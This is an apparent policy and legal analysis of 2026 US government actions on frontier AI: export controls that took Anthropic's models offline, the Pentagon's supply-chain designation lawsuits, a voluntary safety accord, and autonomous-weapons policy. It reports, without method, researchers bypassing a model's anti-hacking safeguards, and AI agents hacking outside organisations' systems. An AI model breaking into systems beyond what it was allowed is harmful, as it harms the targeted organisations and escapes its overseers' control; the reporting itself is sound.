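Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used the act in January 2021 to order rules requiring cloud computing companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Three years later, the Commerce Department proposed that these companies also report foreigners who used their computers to train large AI models. A president might go further and ban American companies from selling access to their models in certain countries.

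The act is poorly suited to controlling what an American company sells to Americans. It also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company would probably make the same argument about a model's answers. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests the justices won't read unstated powers into it just because a president has declared an emergency. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

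### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of technology with military uses. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of what it controls. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which neither the department nor the company has to publish.

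Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the export statute allows, but it can't make the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary or poorly reasoned. This makes export control law attractive to officials who want to act quickly.

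The rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so they would be harder to use against a model that anyone can download than against one that a company runs on its own computers.

### The June 2 order

Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer. The text in the Federal Register covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. An earlier draft called for 90 days of early access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

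Trump also reassured the industry that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. But a standard clause near the end preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of them, getting Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

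Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

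In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models over such flaws would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested the Amazon technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code.

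More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* also cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, Anthropic wasn't protected even though it had already done much of what the June 2 order asked of developers.

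### The administration's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. A senior official told Fox Business that the reason was Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both explanations can be true, because a company that ignores a flaw makes misuse more likely, but a company's attitude is not in itself a ground for export controls.

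Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the department's AI standards center, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

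Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and a serious bypass could have given Fable's users much of that ability. Officials who had just heard of a bypass might reasonably have wanted the model offline while they checked. That is a good reason for a short emergency suspension, but it doesn't explain why the government took more than two weeks to resolve a problem that, if Anthropic's tests are right, older models shared.

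### Why lawyers called the letter novel

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identified three ways the letter went beyond earlier practice.

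First, the government had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item.

Second, the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the customer receives only answers, not the model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software isn't an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

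Third, the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, so a Canadian in Toronto needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk, but they found no precedent for such a broad response.

The letter could be lawful despite its novelty. Congress wrote the 2018 act partly to deal with new technologies, and judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the directive aside, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

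### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he kept the controls on Fable 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. In its public statement, the company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a large amount of computing power.

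In the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept them.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Sam Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks.

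Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate such bypasses. Their draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A public standard could make government decisions more predictable, but these companies are writing a standard that would be used to judge them.

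### What Congress learned

Six days after the shutdown, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency review process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw first, and who would decide when access could return.

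In July, Kessler told the House committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on a company. It is therefore easier for Commerce to impose the requirement than to decide whether to grant the licence. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

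The hearing made part of the decision public, which is more than Congress achieved during most of the Manhattan Project. But it came after Anthropic and the government had settled the matter, and members could reverse the order only by passing a law.

### The White House accord

The administration returned to voluntary commitments in the autumn, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On September 29, Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

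1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

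The board committee could be the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives. But the auditors would report to the company's own board, not to Congress or the public.

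The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

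### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

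The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It answers to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably fire all four of its leaders at will, including the head of a formerly independent commission.

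Clayton has described companies' duties in firmer terms than the accord does. In October he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents, but it can't create that duty by itself. A new statute would be the safest route, though the administration could try to use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did.

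### Are the voluntary terms voluntary?

The accord is nearly voluntary. Companies that attended the signing could decline to sign, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it. But officials have connected the June 2 framework to a penalty. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Spencer Fane concludes that the framework is coercive in practice.

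Companies also cooperate for reasons other than pressure. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the shutdown, and early testing can spare a company an embarrassing failure. Governments often get voluntary cooperation by warning that they may otherwise regulate. Such warnings usually refer to a law that legislators would have to debate and pass, but Kessler was referring to a letter that a single official can send.

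A company could refuse to cooperate and challenge any letter in court. It might well win, given how new the legal arguments are. But until the court ruled, it would have to keep its best model from foreign customers, and perhaps American ones too, while its rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic was also preparing to go public in June, which made a long fight even less attractive. An untested legal power can therefore be nearly as effective as a settled one, because a company may lose less by complying than by finding out whether the power exists.

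Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much pressure there is. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump in September to publish the framework. They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress without information it needs to write a law.

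### Strong authority, weak checks

The June case shows that the government can already strongly control a frontier model. One cabinet member got a product with hundreds of millions of users taken offline in an evening. This worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and could not tell foreigners from Americans. A company that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans under the same order, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

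The legal checks on that control were much weaker. Lutnick didn't need the agreement of a judge, Congress or another department, and the episode lasted 18 days. Even the Supreme Court's exceptionally fast ruling on the steel seizure took 55 days. A judge can suspend an order within days, but only if someone sues at once and can show a strong case without seeing the government's evidence.

Weak checks also make it hard to know why officials acted. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon when the letter arrived, so some people suspected favouritism or revenge. Against that suspicion, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. However, the request to OpenAI did not carry the criminal penalties that backed the order to Anthropic. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,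 told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

The available facts fit both an honest response to a security risk and the punishment of a company that officials disliked. It would have been much easier to tell which if the government had published a standard and applied it to every model with the same capability.

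## Will courts limit the executive on AI and national security?

Howard Lutnick withdrew the June 2026 export controls after 18 days, before a judge could review them. Judges have had much longer to examine Anthropic's other dispute with the government, over the Pentagon's use of its AI model, Claude. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude. The courts applied different statutes, but they also drew opposite conclusions from much the same events.

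### The all-lawful-uses clause

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for national security customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. For a long time these bans didn't worry the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

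In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions if it wanted Claude on a new military AI platform. It wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. In an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

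Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Dario Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance partly because the law wasn't written with AI in mind. A promise to follow the law offers less protection where the law has gaps. An agency might, for instance, buy commercial data on millions of people and have AI assemble a profile of each one.

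### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would formally designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and whose products an agency can exclude. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room, and the government hasn't disputed it.

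Together, the two threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. These positions could be consistent if Hegseth thought that Claude was excellent and Anthropic was merely unreliable. Officials later gave fear of sabotage as their reason, but that is much harder to reconcile with both threats, because nobody would force a company they suspected of sabotage to supply them with software.

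Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

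Hegseth then signed formal designations under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the email, in which Michael asked for one more change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". Michael later accused Anthropic of misleading people about the talks.

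### Two cases

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges to designations under one of the statutes, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other designation, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in California, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted online.

| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
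| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder steps? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No | Yes |
| Did officials punish its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Trump breach the separation of powers? | Anthropic failed to show it | Not part of the case |

### Can a company manipulate its own model?

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare. Lin held that these words describe covert attacks. A company that openly argues about a contract isn't carrying out a covert attack, even if officials find it stubborn.

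Section 4713, which dates from 2018, is broader because it covers "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude. For example, the company blocks help with biological weapons and trains the model to follow a written set of principles. Katsas reasoned that this manipulates how Claude functions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, what a supplier does to a product matters, whatever its motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

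This reasoning does not fully fit the dispute. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned surveillance and autonomous warfare, but Lin found that the company could not technically enforce those terms or even see how the Pentagon used the model. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about what Claude might refuse to do in future. It noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such episode in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

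The courts also disagreed about a question an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in an overseas military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that the record, which relied on Michael's account, didn't show what had worried the executive. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use of Claude.

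Katsas has a good textual argument, because Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one. But lawyers often read the last item in a list in light of the others, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest an enemy. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

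The broad reading also seems to cover every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the reading does cover every major developer, the definition hardly limits whom the Pentagon can exclude. The remaining limits are that the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder step is reasonably available. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group, warns that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

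Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She was appointed by George H.W. Bush and the two judges in the majority by Trump, so all three are Republican appointees. She had already said at the hearing in May that the Pentagon hadn't supported its finding of a risk and that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that she argued in dissent that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, and it contradicts what she said in May, so the summary has probably left out a "not".

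### Refusing a contract or criticising the government

The government can stop buying from a company that rejects its terms, but it can't punish a company for criticising it. The First Amendment claims therefore depended on why officials acted.

Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, in which Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. When Lin asked whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

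The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The government had argued in California that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after it refused the term. Michael's March 4 email gives the government's argument some support, because it suggests that the dispute might have ended if Anthropic had signed. Lin found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public, but she thought this strengthened the case that they were retaliating.

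The government probably had both motives. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop too, or why a company that sold boots to the Army couldn't use Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that wider boycott. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which is much easier to justify as a purchasing decision.

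### A chance to answer

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that this was impossible because a deployed model doesn't change, the company can't access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The executives have a stake in the case, but the government offered no evidence against their account and eventually dropped the claim. The government now argues that Anthropic might tamper with a future version in a way that testing would miss.

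Lin concluded that officials would have learned of their mistake if they had let Anthropic respond first. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, Hesai, a Chinese sensor company, won the right to see and answer the Pentagon's unclassified evidence before being labelled a Chinese military company.

Section 4713 normally requires advance notice too, but it lets an agency act first when there is an urgent national security interest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that there was such an interest and that prompt notice followed by a chance to object was enough. Anthropic objected, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The urgency is hard to see, since the Pentagon planned to keep using the software for up to six months.

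The Pentagon also skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations had attached to § 3252. The intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but the six identical letters he sent didn't discuss any. Lin refused to treat this omission as harmless, because Congress might have responded differently if Hegseth had briefed it properly.

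### The claim that failed in California

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim, the one closest to the steel companies' in *Youngstown*. Anthropic had mentioned several purchasing statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president doesn't violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute gives him. The company hadn't shown that Trump clearly lacked any constitutional power to give such an order.

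Anthropic therefore won because officials had violated its rights and misused a statute, not because the president lacks power over what agencies buy. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. If Trump had calmly ordered agencies to prefer models without usage limits, it isn't clear that Anthropic would have had a case.

### Where the cases stand

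On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a rehearing happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

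In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported in October that Lin had made her order permanent and that nothing further had happened in that case.

The rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude but stop the government-wide ban and the boycott. Even so, the law now favours the Pentagon in any future dispute. Every challenge under § 4713 goes to the D.C. Circuit, so its reading of "manipulate" will apply to the next supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government only had to win once. Officials who want to exclude a company have little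 reason to use § 3252 again.

### Who should decide how AI is used in war?

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which pays for them, but nobody elected Amodei. If the military relied on several AI suppliers, each with its own forbidden uses, one might refuse to help defend a particular ally and another might object to striking a country where it has customers. Commanders can't plan around private policies that may change. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, agrees with Lin that courts must still review national security claims. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

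Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to phone the company for permission during an attack. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. Amodei has said that the company never objected to particular operations.

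On the other side, "lawful" can mean whatever the executive's lawyers decide in secret, as it did for a time with warrantless wiretapping after 2001. Presidents have also depended on people who could refuse to help them. As AI takes over more of those people's work, its suppliers may be among the few outsiders still able to refuse. If the government can punish one supplier severely enough, the others will probably agree to anything. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and the government didn't rebut that figure. Few companies would risk such a loss over a contract clause. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

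Conservatives have also criticised how officials behaved. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) faulted them for making flimsy security allegations and attacking a business on social media.

A company's refusal is an unreliable check, because the company can give in for enough money and voters have no say in what it refuses. But the Pentagon can keep control of its wars without punishing a supplier. It can insist on the all-lawful-uses clause and buy from a company that accepts it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That concern is reasonable, but Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin thought existing rules could deal with it.

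### What the tariffs ruling shows about deference

Judicial deference is courts' practice of accepting the executive's judgment, above all on national security. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so deference now matters most for facts and predictions. The government told the D.C. Circuit that deference is "at its apex" for predictions about security, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. Judge Lin also thought she owed officials deference, but she wanted a concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, and they didn't give her one.

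The Supreme Court was much less deferential in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on most of the world, citing emergencies over drugs and trade deficits. The act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The court ruled 6 to 3 that this power doesn't include tariffs, with two of Trump's appointees in the majority. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that no earlier president had read the act to allow tariffs.

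The ruling was a defeat for Trump on one of the central policies of his presidency, so the justices are clearly willing to rule against a president even in a declared emergency. But they only had to decide what the act allowed, not whether the emergencies were real. Section 4713 plainly allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers, and much of Anthropic's case was about whether officials had good enough reasons to exclude it. Judges are more reluctant to reject a defense secretary's claim that a danger exists than to rule that a president lacks a power.

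That doesn't fully explain why Anthropic lost. The meaning of "manipulate" was a legal question too, and the D.C. Circuit could have read the word as cautiously as the Supreme Court read "regulate". The stakes may have mattered. Tariffs cost importers well over $100 billion. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed that against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

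The tariffs ruling also shows how a president can obey a court and still keep much of a policy. On the day he lost, Trump announced a replacement tariff under a 1974 trade law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes from the start, so it already had a second legal basis when it lost in California.

### Delay, secrecy and who can sue

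Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast even compared with the steel case. Final rulings took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. By then, the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year while importers fought them in court. A temporary order can therefore matter more than the final judgment, and the D.C. Circuit refused to grant one.

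The government didn't ask for an emergency suspension of Lin's March order, and it hadn't ended Anthropic's federal contracts by the time she made her final ruling. But this is weak evidence that officials would obey a court order that seriously hindered them. They still had the § 4713 designation, and Lin hadn't ordered them to use Claude or give up any military capability.

Anthropic also benefited because the government filed its entire record in public, including Michael's memo, which became some of the best evidence against the government. Officials could be more careful next time. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation and, when it does so, bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken "under such authority". A Lawfare analysis argues that a company would still have several ways into court, partly because this bar may cover only the decision to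 withhold information. Even so, a company that can't see the reasons for its exclusion will struggle to prove them false.

Anthropic could easily show that it had suffered an injury, as anyone who sues must, because the president had named it in public and customers were calling. The people its two restrictions were meant to protect would find this much harder. An American whose data an AI system searches in secret may never learn of it, and suspicion alone wasn't enough for the people who challenged Section 702 surveillance in 2013. The Anthropic cases were about how the government may treat a company that refuses to help, and neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

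## Do humans control the military's use of AI?

No court has ruled on autonomous weapons, so the main limits on them are the law of war and the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon says that people make every decision to strike, which may well be true. But an officer who approves a target without the time or information to notice a mistake has little control over who dies.

### What the policy requires

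The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, but its current rules on review come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The design of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

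The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version of the directive says which levels are appropriate. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had become central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have sent a strong signal.

War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office rewrote the directive, says the directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. A commander can also exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator.

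Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before approving a weapon for fielding, they also require results from realistic tests and proof that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

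All of these officials work for the Pentagon, which can rewrite the directive at any time. The directive is therefore not a constitutional constraint, though some senators want to put rules on autonomous weapons into law. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

In June 2026, Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI and requires military AI to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand.

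The directive also has a large gap because it covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets. If an officer picks a building from a list that AI helped to produce and fires a guided missile at it, the missile would normally count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The military relied heavily on such software in its war with Iran.

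### From data to target list

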